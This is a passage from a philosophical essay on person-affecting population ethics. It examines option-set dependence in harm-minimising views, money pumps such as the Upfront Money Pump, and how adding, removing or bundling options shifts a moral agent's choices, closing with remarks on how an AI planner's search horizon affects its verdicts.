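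If the agent creates Amy and then reconsiders, no remaining plan ends with only Bobby, so the agent may now decline to create him. Defenders of this reply see nothing odd in the change. Pulling both levers creates Amy and prevents Bobby's existence, whereas pulling the right lever after the left one only prevents Bobby's existence. Because these acts have different effects, they can have different verdicts. On this view, the third step of Thornley's argument fails.

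We can check this with Meacham's measure of harm if we treat the four plans as the agent's option set. As before, creating only Amy leaves her 99 short of Bobby. In the plan that creates both, we can match Bobby with himself and Amy with no one better off.

| Plan | Harm before the first choice | Harm after creating Amy |
|---|---|---|
| Amy and Bobby | 0 | 0 |
| Only Bobby | 0 | no longer available |
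| No one | 0 | no longer available |
| Only Amy | 99 | 0 |

The harm of creating only Amy falls from 99 to 0 as soon as the agent creates her. Ruling out W3 similarly lowered the harm of W2, but that was a mistake, because W3 was still possible. Here the agent can no longer create only Bobby, and Amy's existence is settled. Who will exist matters on a person-affecting view, so the agent can change its verdict here without failing the third test of stable agency.

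The agent can still end up with the forbidden outcome. It can create Amy as part of a plan to create both, then change its mind and decline to create Bobby, which the view permits at the second step. To prevent this, the agent would have to predict its second choice before making the first, and create Amy only if it expects to create Bobby too.

Backward induction is the usual method for such predictions. The agent works out what it would do at the last choice, takes that as given, and decides what to do at the choice before. But at the last choice in Two-Shot Non-Identity, both options are permissible, so the agent can't predict from the view alone which it will take. It needs to know how it breaks ties or have some way to bind itself in advance.

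If an agent must bind itself to creating Bobby before it creates Amy, we can ask why. When a traveller in danger binds himself to pay a rescuer who would otherwise drive off, he does it because he will be better off. Binding the agent does not make Amy better off, and it benefits Bobby only if existence is a benefit. A defender can reply that avoiding a plan that is wrong by the standards of the agent's own view is reason enough. This reply is reasonable for anyone who already accepts those standards, but it doesn't help an agent that cannot bind itself. Once such an agent has created Amy, a defender must either allow it to decline to create Bobby, which the lashed levers would not have allowed, or forbid this because of what the agent did earlier.

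### A second test for planning ahead

Adelstein objects to looking ahead on other grounds. He imagines two buttons. The first creates a happy person who will live for 70 years and gives a 70-year-old stranger one extra year. The second lets the new person live to 90 but takes back the stranger's extra year. Adelstein thinks each button is worth pressing when its turn comes. The only net effect of pressing both is to create someone who lives to 90, so he concludes that we have *some* reason to create happy people, not that we must.

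On Meacham's view, with each year of life counted as one unit of welfare, the verdicts depend on how many options the agent considers:

| Options considered | Harm of pressing neither | Harm of pressing only the first | Harm of pressing both | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, or only the first | 1 | 0 | – | Only the first |
| Only the first, or both | – | 20 | 1 | Both |
| All three | 1 | 20 | 1 | Neither, or both |

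An agent that considers only the next button must press the first for the stranger's sake and then the second for the new person's sake. It ends up with a duty to create a happy person, although the stranger is no better off than before. If a single button had the same effect as pressing both, the same agent would be permitted not to press it. An agent that considers all three outcomes from the start has no such duty, whether there is one button or two.

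Adelstein anticipates this escape and thinks it irrational. He imagines a woman who is about to create a baby, and doing so will also help a stranger. A friend offers to give the baby 20 million times as much benefit if the stranger forgoes the help. The woman says that the offer is good, that she would accept it if she had the baby, and that because of it she will not have the baby. Adelstein argues that when an act makes a good option available later, that option should count in favour of the act.

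Adelstein's example does show an awkward feature of planning ahead on Meacham's view. The agent must press the first button if it is the only one, but may press neither if the second is also available. If the agent presses neither, the stranger loses the year that the agent would otherwise have had to give him. Adding the second button still doesn't make it wrong to create the person, because the agent may press both. Adelstein also argues that an agent who refuses the first button must change its evaluation after pressing it. On Meacham's view it need not, because pressing only the first button counts as 20 units of harm both before and after the agent presses it. Adelstein's charge applies to views that fix each pairwise ranking in advance, which Meacham's view does not do.

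### Promises and other past choices

A defender might instead accept that past choices affect what is permissible now. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house must turn up, although she would otherwise have been free to stay at home. Resolute choice also lets an earlier plan govern a later act. Thornley does not deny that past choices can matter in these ways, but claims that they should not in cases like Two-Shot Non-Identity.

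Once Amy exists, creating Bobby does nothing for her, so a duty to create him would have to be for his own sake or for no one's. Either reason would be just as strong if Amy had never existed. This suggests that the agent would have a duty to create Bobby whatever happened before, which is contrary to neutrality.

The usual explanations of the wide verdict don't apply at the second step. James Woodward argues that creating Amy instead of Bobby would violate Amy's rights, and Seana Shiffrin argues that it would illegitimately harm her in order to benefit her. Hare appeals to what is worse for "your child", and Frick's Selection Requirement covers a choice between two possible people. These are reasons not to create Amy instead of Bobby, but by the second step she already exists, and the only question is whether Bobby will exist too.

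Promises are different because breaking one lets down somebody who has a claim, such as a friend you agreed to meet. The agent lets nobody down by declining to create Bobby.

It also matters where the duty is supposed to come from. Suppose a gust of wind had pulled the left lever. Amy would still exist at 1, and the agent would face the same choice about Bobby. If the agent must still create him, everyone's duties to have children could depend on how many badly-off people already exist, whoever created them. If the agent need not create him, the duty comes from the agent's own past conduct. Promises also create duties in this way, but with a promise we can explain why the agent's conduct gave somebody a claim.

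Plans are a better comparison. If an agent creates Amy as part of a permissible plan to create both people, abandoning the plan halfway would lead to the one outcome the agent was not allowed to choose at the start. The agent therefore has some reason to continue, which a parent who had Amy without any thought of Bobby does not have. The plan still doesn't identify anyone for whose sake the agent should continue. But an agent that keeps to its plans needs to remember only the plan it is carrying out, whereas a restrictive agent would need a record of everyone it had ever created or declined to create.

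## Whether an agent can be led to pay for nothing

An agent can revise a plan several times before anyone in it exists, and each revision can come at a price. A simple money pump from online discussion exploits this. It targets the plain intuition in Narveson's slogan, that making people happy is good and making happy people is neutral. Three futures differ only in what happens to Alice:

- Alice never exists;
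- Alice exists and is slightly happy;
- Alice exists and is very happy.

Someone guided by the intuition starts with the first future. She accepts one cent to switch to the second, because creating Alice is neutral and the cent is a gain. She then pays a dollar to switch to the third, because Alice is now going to exist and would be much happier there. Finally, she accepts another cent to switch back to the first, since Alice's existence is still neutral. She is back in the first future and has lost 98 cents.

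Giving a little weight to creating happy lives doesn't prevent the loss. Suppose a very happy life counts for 2 units if Alice is going to exist anyway, but only 0.2 when the question is whether to create her. The agent will switch from the first future to the second for nothing, pay 1 unit to reach the third, and accept half a unit to return to the first, since it values what it gives up at only 0.2. It is then back where it started, with half a unit less.

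In reply, a philosopher pointed out that four standard kinds of person-affecting view each refuse one of the trades. Presentists count only people who exist now, and necessitarians count only people who will exist whatever the agent does, so neither would pay the dollar for Alice. Actualists count everyone who will in fact exist. They may refuse the last trade, because if they refuse it, Alice will exist and her welfare will matter. Harm-minimisers refuse the first trade, because a slightly happy Alice is worse off than she could have been.

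The reply about harm-minimisers assumes that the agent considers all three futures from the start. If it considers only the first two, a slightly happy Alice is as well off as she can be, and the agent must take the cent because doing so benefits someone who exists. It will then also make the other two trades if the dollar matters less than the improvement in Alice's life. So whether a harm-minimiser avoids the money pump depends on how it makes a series of choices.

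### A pump on three populations

In Alice's case, the exploiter has to pay the agent twice. We can use the cycle of W1 (ten people at 10), W2 (ten at 10 and ten at 5) and W3 (twenty at 9) to build a pump in which the agent pays in two of the three trades. This pump applies Meacham's measure of harm to a series of trades that he does not consider.

Suppose the agent is planning a settlement whose residents will be born decades from now. The current plan is W1. Ruth, who is alive today and has a welfare of 100, receives any gain and bears any loss when the plan changes. Because she already exists, we match her with herself, and every unit she loses counts as a unit of harm.

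| Trade | Ruth's welfare | Harm of refusing | Harm of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 to W2 | 100 to 101 | 1 | 0 |
| W2 to W3 | 101 to 72 | 40 | 39 |
| W3 to W1 | 72 to 63 | 10 | 9 |

In the first trade, neither population contains anyone who falls short, so Ruth's gain, however small, requires the agent to switch. The second trade spares future people 30 units of harm, so the agent must switch if Ruth loses less than 30. The third spares them 10, so the agent must switch if she loses less than 10. After the third trade, the plan is W1 again and Ruth has lost 37. A second round would take her down to 26.

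The pump works only while the plans can still change and none of the future people exist. Once the twenty residents of W2 or W3 have been born, the agent can no longer bring about W1, in which ten of them never exist. Killing those ten would produce a different outcome, in which their lives are cut short. The pump is therefore more of a threat to planners, who may revise a proposal many times before acting on it, than to parents who already have a child.

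The agent must also ignore later offers. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls this *myopic choice*, which means assessing each choice as if it were the only one the agent would ever make. Money-pump arguments have used myopic agents since 1955, when Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes imagined a department head who takes bribes from a man with cyclic preferences over three academic posts. The usual objection is that the man should foresee the outcome of the trades.

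If the harm-minimiser sees all three offers coming, it can compare every outcome it could reach:

| Final plan | Ruth's welfare | Harm to future people | Harm to Ruth | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1, refusing the first offer | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| W2 | 101 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| W3 | 72 | 10 | 29 | 39 |
| W1, after all three trades | 63 | 0 | 38 | 38 |

The agent must refuse the first offer, so Ruth misses a gain of 1 but keeps the 37 units she would otherwise have lost. Option-set dependence protects the agent here because, on Meacham's view, the prospect of W3 makes W2 harmful before the agent has moved to it.

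Someone can still exploit the agent with offers it did not foresee. Suppose the agent knows only about the first offer and accepts it for Ruth's sake, and the exploiter then reveals the other two. Even if the agent now compares every outcome it can still reach, it makes both remaining trades, because W2 does 40 units of harm, W3 does 39 and returning to W1 does 38. Ruth ends up with 63.

Gustafsson doesn't count such cases as evidence of irrationality, because anyone can lose to a trader who knows more. This seems right, but surprise offers can't return an agent to its starting point poorer if it has a fixed ranking of outcomes and knows what each trade would lead to, because each trade it accepts moves it up the ranking. The harm-minimiser lacks this protection because a new offer can change the comparison between plans it has already considered.

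### When looking ahead leads to paying

In the pump above, an agent that uses *backward induction* starts from the last trade and predicts that if it reached W3, it would pay to return to W1. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to W1 with Ruth at 63. If the agent compares that outcome only with staying at W2 with Ruth at 101, it refuses the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between W2 with Ruth at 101 and W1 with Ruth at 100, so the agent accepts it and stops. It hasn't paid for nothing, but it has left ten people at 5 when it could have given them 9.

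But an exploiter can design the offers to catch an agent that looks ahead. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes a persistent exploiter who makes offers over three rounds. If the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it in the next round, so refusing once doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps what it has. Backward induction then leads an agent with cyclic preferences to accept every trade and end up paying for what it had at the start.

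This argument requires the agent to predict that it would choose rationally even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. That prediction is questionable, because an agent at such a point would have some evidence against its own rationality. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids the problem by having the exploiter ask for payment first. Its Upfront Money Pump presents the offers in reverse order and ends as soon as the agent accepts one.

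We can test it on the settlement. The plan is W1 and Ruth has 100, and if the agent refuses every offer, nothing changes. The exploiter first offers W1 with Ruth at 63, which is simply a loss. If the agent refuses, the next offer is W3 with Ruth at 72, and the last is W2 with Ruth at 101. The agent reasons from the last offer back to the first:

| Offer | Expected result of refusing | Harm of accepting | Harm of refusing |
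|---|---|---|---|
| Third: W2, Ruth at 101 | W1, Ruth at 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Second: W3, Ruth at 72 | W2, Ruth at 101 | 39 | 40 |
| First: W1, Ruth at 63 | W3, Ruth at 72 | 9 | 10 |

So the agent accepts the first offer. Ruth loses 37 and the settlement plan stays as it was, although the agent knew about every offer and could have refused them all.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume only that the agent stays rational, and expects to, at points it can reach by rational choices. Suppose the agent could rationally refuse the first offer. It would then still be rational when the second offer came. If it could rationally refuse that too, it would expect to accept W2 at the third. But it must choose W3 over W2, so it can't rationally refuse the second offer and would accept W3. It would rather pay at the first offer than end up with W3, so it can't rationally refuse the first offer either.

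The argument still works for verdicts that vary with the option set. The table compares only two outcomes at a time, the one on offer and the one the agent expects if it refuses. Meacham's definition of a peak covers every outcome the agent could bring about at the time of the choice, which may include outcomes it doesn't expect to choose. If we count all of these, the four outcomes available at the first offer involve the same 1, 40, 39 and 38 units of harm as before. The agent would most like to refuse everything. But once only the third offer remains, W3 is no longer available, W2 involves no harm, and the agent will accept W2 for the sake of Ruth's one unit. Because it predicts this, it would take W3 at the second offer, at a harm of 39 instead of 40. At the first offer, it therefore prefers paying, at a harm of 38, to ending with W3, so it still pays 37 for nothing.

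The choice between these two measures affects how much the agent can lose. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a longer pump that takes more than a million dollars in one payment from an agent whose cyclic preferences stay the same as it gets poorer. The same method works on a harm-minimiser that compares two outcomes at a time. If we add three offers before the existing ones (W1 with Ruth at 26, W3 with Ruth at 35 and W2 with Ruth at 64), this agent accepts the first and Ruth loses 74. Every three further offers add another 37 to her loss. An agent that counts all the outcomes it could still reach would refuse the three new offers, because the later offer of W3 makes W2 with Ruth at 64 very harmful. It would still accept W1 with Ruth at 63 afterwards.

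The pump doesn't depend on the complicated cycle of populations. It also works on the choice between creating no one, Amy at 1 or Bobby at 100. These verdicts were path independent when the choice affected nobody else, but small gains to Ruth can turn them into a strict cycle. Suppose she has 100 and the agent is planning to create no one. The exploiter makes these offers in order:

- create no one, with Ruth at 4;
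- create Bobby, with Ruth at 3;
- create Amy, with Ruth at 101.

At the last offer, the agent must create Amy, because Ruth gains 1 unit. At the second, creating Bobby would cause Ruth to lose 98, but Amy would be 99 units worse off than Bobby, so the agent must create Bobby. At the first, creating no one leaves Ruth 1 unit better off than creating Bobby, so the agent must accept, with the result that Ruth loses 96 and no one is created.

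### If creating no one and creating Amy are incomparable

A defender can block this pump by denying that one unit for Ruth settles whether to create Amy. Perhaps creating Amy and creating no one are incomparable, and remain so after a small gain or loss. The agent may then choose either at the last offer, so the exploiter can't rely on it to make the choice the pump requires.

The agent is still exposed to a looser kind of money pump. It may switch from creating no one to creating Amy, and may then switch back in a way that leaves Ruth slightly worse off. If it makes both switches, it ends up creating no one, which it could have done without the loss to Ruth. Gustafsson calls pumps like this non-forcing, because the agent is not required to go along at every step. They are a poor way to exploit an agent, since it may stop halfway and the exploiter could be left with an unprofitable trade.

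Gustafsson still thinks the whole sequence is irrational. He also argues that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, a sequence can't violate a requirement of rationality unless one of the choices in it does. Otherwise the agent would do nothing wrong at any point in the sequence, and the requirement could never guide its choices. This counts against restrictive wide views that permit each act but not the sequence. A defender could reply that an agent chooses plans as well as single acts, so a requirement on sequences can guide it when it forms a plan. But that guidance is useful only if the agent then has some reason to keep to the plan.

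### A pump without predictions

In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Dougherty replaces backward induction with dominance reasoning. An agent should accept an offer if accepting is better whatever it does about the other offers. In his example, Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each. A seller offers to swap her vanilla for strawberry at a small price, then a pint of strawberry for chocolate, and finally a pint of chocolate for vanilla.

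Jones can accept or refuse each of the three swaps. Whatever she does about the other two, accepting a swap replaces a flavour with one she prefers. So she accepts all three and ends up with one pint of each flavour again, but less money. Refusing the first swap wouldn't help her, because the other two would still be available. She knows all this from the start and still prefers to accept.

Dougherty admits that his argument assumes Jones's preferences between flavours stay the same however much ice cream she already has, and that her decisions don't influence one another. He can't extend it to someone who has cyclic preferences about single pints but loses them once she has two.

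We can apply his argument to the harm-minimiser by imagining three settlements, one planned as W1, one as W2 and one as W3. The agent can switch the first to W2, so that Ruth gains 1; the second to W3, so that she loses 29; and the third to W1, so that she loses 9. If it makes all three switches, there is again one settlement of each kind, but Ruth has fallen from 100 to 63.

The first limit does not matter here. If we match people across all the settlements together, accepting each switch does less harm than refusing it under all four combinations of the other two decisions. The first switch only adds ten happy people and benefits Ruth. The second keeps the number of people the same and raises their total welfare by 30, which is more than Ruth loses. The third always avoids 10 units of harm to future people and does 9 units of harm to Ruth.

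However, this result depends on comparing outcomes in pairs. Refusing everything and accepting everything lead to identical settlements, so if we measure harm against all eight outcomes, refusing everything does 37 units less. Harm measured this way gives a single ranking of the eight. If accepting an offer were always better on that ranking, accepting the offers one by one would improve the outcome at each step, so accepting everything would be better than refusing everything. But it is worse. So for at least one offer, there is some combination of responses to the others that makes accepting it no better than refusing it, and the dominance argument fails.

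Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also question whether the decisions can be independent. Dougherty suggests that they are if Jones's choices don't change her later preferences and she always acts on those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that a choice might damage her later rationality. Independence faces a more basic difficulty for a harm-minimiser that measures harm against everything it can still reach, because each choice removes outcomes and this can change how much harm the remaining ones do. Dougherty's pump therefore threatens an agent that compares plans two at a time, whereas the Upfront Money Pump also exploits one that compares everything still available.

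### What pairwise verdicts imply about larger choices

One could object that all these arguments rely too heavily on pairwise verdicts. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, makes this objection to another argument of Gustafsson's, which involves no trading. If someone prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, and must choose one of the three, he will prefer another option to whichever one he chooses. Gustafsson took this to show what is wrong with cyclic preferences even if nobody exploits them.

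Levy replies that preferences over pairs don't determine what someone prefers when all three options are available. He uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Staying at home seems cowardly to Maurice when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when the alternative is Rome. When he can do any of the three, he may happily go to Rome, since he sees that as cultured and not cowardly. Levy thinks that even someone whose cyclic preferences lack as good an explanation could view the three-way choice differently from the pairwise ones and be content with what he picks.

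This describes the harm-minimiser well. When it can choose among W1 (Ruth at 100), W2 (Ruth at 101) and W3 (Ruth at 72), it must choose W1, and it has a reason for each part of the ranking. It has no reason to regret that choice just because it would have chosen W2 if W3 had been unavailable.

Levy's objection doesn't protect the agent when its options expire one at a time. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent ranks all the options at the start and would be content to refuse every offer. It pays because it knows that it will later have to choose between W1 and W2 alone, and that its verdict on that pair will then apply.

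### Keeping to the original plan

If the agent could trust itself to refuse the third offer, it would have no reason to pay at the first. *Resolute choice* means adopting a plan and keeping to it even where the agent would have chosen otherwise without the plan. A resolute harm-minimiser decides at the start to refuse every offer, so Ruth keeps her 100.

Gustafsson argues that this defence loses its appeal once we ask how the agent keeps to the plan. If it simply acts against its own preference at the third offer, it seems irrational then. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences the argument was directed against. If adopting the plan makes it unable to accept, it had an extra option, binding itself, that was not part of the original problem. An exploiter could also face an agent for which binding itself is not worthwhile.

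The agent might instead care about having kept to its plan, but Gustafsson replies that merely having made a plan gives no reason to follow it once the original reasons for it have gone. For the same reason, he thinks it irrational to care about avoiding money pumps for its own sake. He allows that an agent might keep to a plan whenever it has no preference for abandoning it. That would help an agent that regards creating Amy and creating no one as incomparable, but not the harm-minimiser, which must accept the third offer for Ruth's sake.

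On Meacham's definition, the harm-minimiser has lost its original reason for refusing W2 by the third offer, because W3 is no longer available. If it refuses anyway, Ruth misses out on a gain of 1, and no remaining harm justifies this.

But why should the agent stop counting W3? If it accepts the third offer, ten people will live at 5 who could have lived at 9 had it accepted the second. Letting the second offer expire doesn't weaken their complaint. So an agent that still counts W3 is recognising what it could have done for the people it is about to create, rather than caring about a past loss or a plan for its own sake.

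With this change, W2 still involves 40 units of harm at the third offer and W1 involves 1, so the agent refuses. It can therefore refuse the first two offers as well, and the pump fails. This seems a better defence for a harm-minimiser than general resoluteness. The drawback, as in the case of Amy and Bobby, is that the agent has to let some past choices affect what is permissible now, and it needs a principled way to decide which ones.

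A simpler policy would be to refuse any trade that leaves the settlement plan unchanged and Ruth worse off. The agent would then refuse the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump but still accept W3 at the second, leaving Ruth at 72, a loss of 28. The agent would not have paid for nothing, because the plan would have changed, but it would regard the new plan as worse than its original one.

### Bad luck or a fault in the view

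If the agent has no satisfactory way to escape, has it done anything irrational, or was it only unlucky to meet an unusual exploiter?

Gustafsson's argument relies on two principles. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. The second is that if preferences force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in at least one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. His reason for the second is that rationality can't depend on luck. If the second principle is right, it doesn't matter how rarely anyone meets a money pump.

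An agent can miss some opportunities without violating these principles. Gustafsson considers an infinite series of offers that each give the agent more money, but an agent that accepts them all must give everything back and pay a penalty. Someone who simply prefers more money to less can't avoid forgoing a sure gain there. He concludes that forgoing a gain, unlike paying for what one could have kept, isn't a sign of irrationality.

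David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, thought similar arguments about betting matter because they show that someone holds contradictory opinions about the same transaction, even though the danger of losing money to a clever bookmaker is remote. This diagnosis fits the plain intuition about Alice quite well. Someone who takes a cent to create her, and later a cent not to, after paying a dollar to make her happier, seems to value her happiness inconsistently. The diagnosis fits the harm-minimiser less well. Its verdict on moving from W1 to W2 changes because W3 would give ten people better lives, and defenders and critics of option-set dependence disagree about whether that is a contradiction.

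Rabinowicz also questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational. He compares his pump with a series of bets against someone who violates Reflection, roughly the principle that our present beliefs should fit the beliefs we expect to have later. That series also works only if the bookmaker is persistent. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave the question open.

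If one rejects Gustafsson's principles, then, an agent exploited by the Upfront Money Pump need not be irrational. But most of this debate concerns people who lose their own money by acting on their own preferences. Here the agent acts on a moral view, and Ruth loses 37 units of welfare. No future person gains anything, and the agent knew from the start that refusing every offer would have spared her. On a view that requires us to minimise harm to particular people, this should count as a failure, whether or not the agent was irrational.

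## How adding, removing or bundling options changes what the agent does

The exploiter in a money pump needs the agent to accept a trade, but someone who controls the agent's options can often influence the agent without one. For example, a landowner can open or close a site, and a supplier can refuse to sell two things separately. On a wide view, such changes can alter what the agent ought to do among options that were available all along. If the controller never lies and the agent always knows what each available option would lead to, any influence the controller has comes from the agent's moral view, not from false beliefs.

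### Adding an option the agent will reject

Morgenbesser chooses apple pie over blueberry, then switches to blueberry when he hears that there is also cherry. In the moral version of this pattern, which Thornley calls *Losers Can Dislodge Winners*, adding an option can make a previously permissible option wrong, even though the added option is itself wrong in the larger set. Someone who controls the agent's options could then force its choice by adding options it must not choose, and give it more freedom by removing such options.

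His main example is *Expanded Non-Identity*, which adds a third option to the choice between Amy and Bobby:

- create Amy at 1;
- create Bobby at 100;
- create both, at 10 each.

Narrow views permit creating either Amy or Bobby when those are the only options, but they face a problem when the agent can also create both at welfare 10 each. If creating only Amy remains permissible, the agent may reject an option that is better for Amy, gives Bobby a good life too, and leaves them equally well off. If creating both is permissible, the agent may cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add one mediocre life, which even total utilitarianism forbids. If neither is permissible, the agent must create only Bobby, so adding a wrong option has made it wrong to create only Amy.

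A defender of a narrow view can say that creating only Amy now harms her, because she could have had 10. But the agent then creates Bobby alone, which does nothing for Amy. It can't be doing this for Bobby's sake either, because then it would have had to create him when there were only two options.

Wide views avoid this problem because they forbid creating Amy even before the third option is added. On the harm-minimising view, creating only Amy does 99 units of harm, creating both does 90, and creating only Bobby does none, so the agent must create Bobby whether or not the third option is available.

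But wide views don't always avoid this problem. In Patten's case, which Meacham calls *Asymmetric Creation*, the agent may create either the pair at 5 and 10 or no one. If it can also create the pair at 6 and 9, it must create no one. A controller who wanted to prevent the first pair from existing could therefore offer the second, confident that the agent would turn it down.

Meacham defends this verdict by comparing it with *Dominant Creation*, where the second pair has 10 and 20 and leaves the first pair 15 units short in total. The comparison answers critics who object whenever a new option changes the verdict on an old one, but not those who object only when adding a wrong option makes a permissible one wrong. The pair added in Dominant Creation is itself permissible. The narrower objection rests on Aizerman's axiom, stated in terms of adding a wrong option instead of removing one. The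 basic wide view satisfies that axiom in the choice between creating no one, creating Amy and creating Bobby, although it violates Meacham's independence condition.

Adding an option can also make a previously wrong option permissible. Thornley, in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, finds this in Podgorski's theory, which compares options in pairs using possible people's complaints. Suppose the agent can create either Amy at 100, or Amy at 0 and Bobby at 2. Amy has a complaint of strength 100 against the second option, and Bobby's good life offsets only 2 of it. The first option therefore defeats the second, so the agent must choose the first.

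A controller now adds a third option, which creates only Bobby, at 1. The second option defeats it because Bobby is better off at 2. The first option doesn't defeat it, because the two have nobody in common and both lives are good. Podgorski's theory rules out an option only if some rival defeats both it and everything it defeats. The first option still defeats the second but doesn't defeat the third, so the second becomes permissible. Adding an option that is itself wrong has therefore made it permissible to reduce Amy's welfare from 100 to 0.

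The harm-minimising view avoids this result because it is wide. Saturation matches Bobby at 1 with Amy at 100, so creating only Bobby does 99 units of harm. Creating both does 98 and creating Amy at 100 does none, so the agent must still create Amy at 100.

### Removing an option

Removing an option can reverse a harm-minimiser's choice between the remaining two. Suppose that Q already exists, P does not, and the agent has three options, *x*, *y* and *z*:

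| Option | Q | P | Harm if z is available | Harm if z is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 5 | does not exist | 3 | 3 |
| *y* | 8 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| *z* | 0 | 11 | 8 | – |

Because Q already exists, we match her with herself. Her peak is 8 whether or not *z* is available, so she is 3 units short in *x*. P's peak is 11 if *z* is available, so she is 10 units short in *y*. If *z* is not available, P's peak is 1, and *y* does no harm. So the agent must choose *x* when all three options are available, but *y* when only *x* and *y* are.

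Q can take advantage of this. Suppose *z* depends on a water source on her land. If she destroys the source, the agent that would have left her at 5 must raise her to 8 and create P at 1. She gains 3 units by making a much better life for P impossible, without saying anything false. A neighbour who did not want P to exist could do the opposite by finding a new source that makes *z* possible.

The case of Anne and Bob involved a similar reversal, but there the displaced option beat each of the others in a pairwise choice. Thomas notes that McDermott's 2019 revision of harm minimisation no longer makes such an option wrong, although it also permits the inferior one. A better rule for combining the pairwise verdicts can therefore fix that case.

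Here no option beats both of the others. The agent must choose *y* over *x*, and *x* over *z*. It must also choose *z* over *y*, since P's shortfall of 10 in *y* exceeds Q's shortfall of 8 in *z*. These verdicts form a strict cycle, so any rule that respects them and selects one option from the three gives a controller something to work with:

- If the rule selects *x*, removing *z* moves the agent to *y*.
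- If it selects *y*, removing *x* moves the agent to *z*.
- If it selects *z*, removing *y* moves the agent to *x*.

In each case, the controller removes an option that the agent wasn't going to choose. If differences in harm determine the strengths of reasons, Thomas's method selects *y*, because the case for *z* over *y* is the weakest in the cycle. Destroying the water source would then make no difference. But anyone who could rule out *x* would make the agent switch from *y* to *z*, and Q would fall from 8 to 0.

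The same thing happens on a much larger scale in a case of Huemer's, which the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Repugnance and replacement* applies to a range of views. In world A, the million people who already exist have a welfare of 100 each. World A+ gives them 101 each and adds 99 million people at 1. World Z has the same 100 million people as A+, all at 3. If all three worlds are possible, choosing A does 1 million units of harm, choosing A+ does 198 million and choosing Z does 98 million, so a harm-minimiser must choose A. If Z is impossible, choosing A+ does no harm, and the agent must add the 99 million people.

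The essay defends choosing A when Z is possible. If the original people give up their extra unit rather than treat newcomers unfairly, they hurt only themselves, and the newcomers never exist, so they cannot complain. This defence is good if the original people make the choice, but weaker if another agent makes it for them, as with Q, who loses 3 units and may never have agreed to it.

The essay leans towards a view based on the economist Partha Dasgupta's. This view first rules out any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people, then selects whichever remaining outcome is best for those who exist in all of them. The first step rules out A+, because Z is better, and the second selects A over Z. But if we add one person to Z, the numbers no longer match, so the first step rules out nothing and the second selects A+. A controller could therefore bring about 99 million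 barely good lives by adding one person to Z, a population of 100 million that the agent was never going to create.

### Splitting a package and tying options together

In a single choice between *x* and *z*, the agent must keep *x*, because Q would lose 5. But a controller can split the change into two steps. It first offers *y* in place of *x*, which the agent must accept for Q's sake. Once *x* is no longer available, but before P exists, the controller offers *z*. The agent must accept this too, for P's sake, and Q ends up at 0. The agent is required to take both steps here, whereas in Two-Shot Non-Identity it was only permitted to.

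The controller can do this without lying, but must not mention *z* too early. If the controller announces both offers at the start, an agent that looks ahead sees that accepting *y* would lead it to *z*, which it rejects in comparison with *x*. It therefore refuses *y*, and Q stays at 5. With no second offer, the agent would accept *y* and Q would have 8. The controller can therefore choose whether Q gets 8, 5 or, by making the second offer a surprise, 0.

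Tying options together can be just as effective. Option *y* gives Q 3 more units and creates P at 1. If the agent could help Q without creating P, that new option would do no harm. The agent could choose it whether or not *z* was available, and with *z* available it would be the only permissible option. Q would have 8 either way, so nobody could reduce her to 5 by adding *z*. The reversal requires Q's gain to depend on P's existence, so a supplier can create the conditions for it by selling the two only as a package.

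Packages can also combine good lives with bad ones. In a talk on his paper, Thomas describes a choice between leaving Adam as he is and adding Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, along with Abel, whose life would be slightly bad (−1). A harm-minimiser must refuse the package because of Abel. It would be free to create Eve and Cain without him, so a controller can prevent their existence by offering them only together with Abel.

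Thomas doesn't find the refusal compelling. Using Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it, he suggests that the two good lives might justify creating all three people without requiring it. A controller could exploit this more lenient view by bundling Abel with two happy people, knowing that the agent would never create him on his own. But a total utilitarian would also create all three, and would leave Abel out if it could. Any agent that weighs good against bad will respond to such bundles, so this kind of influence is not a particular objection to wide views.

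### Search, horizon and ability

An agent's options can change without anyone manipulating them. An AI agent often has to build its own option set by searching some distance ahead for plans and keeping those it can carry out. Two copies of an agent with the same moral view may therefore have different options. One finds *x* and *y*, and chooses *y*. The other searches longer, also finds *z*, and chooses *x*. They disagree about whether to help Q only because one knows of a plan, *z*, that neither would adopt.

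The agent's planning horizon and abilities matter in the same way. If *z* will be possible only after several years, an agent that plans one year ahead raises Q to 8, while one that plans ten years ahead and counts *z* among its options leaves her at 5. An upgrade that made an agent capable of *z* would, like more search, make it stop helping Q, even though it would never use the new ability.

The agent's choice can also depend on when it removes forbidden plans. Suppose its operators forbid any plan that leaves an existing person at 0, which rules out *z*. If the software deletes *z* before it measures harm, the agent chooses *y*. If it measures harm across all three plans first, the agent chooses *x*. An engineer who moved the filter to save computing time could therefore reverse the agent's policy without changing which plans are forbidden.

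On the harm-minimising view, adding or removing an option doesn't change how the agent ranks the others if every option contains the same number of people. Even planning a railway changes who will be born, but that alone doesn't make the agent's verdicts depend on the option set.

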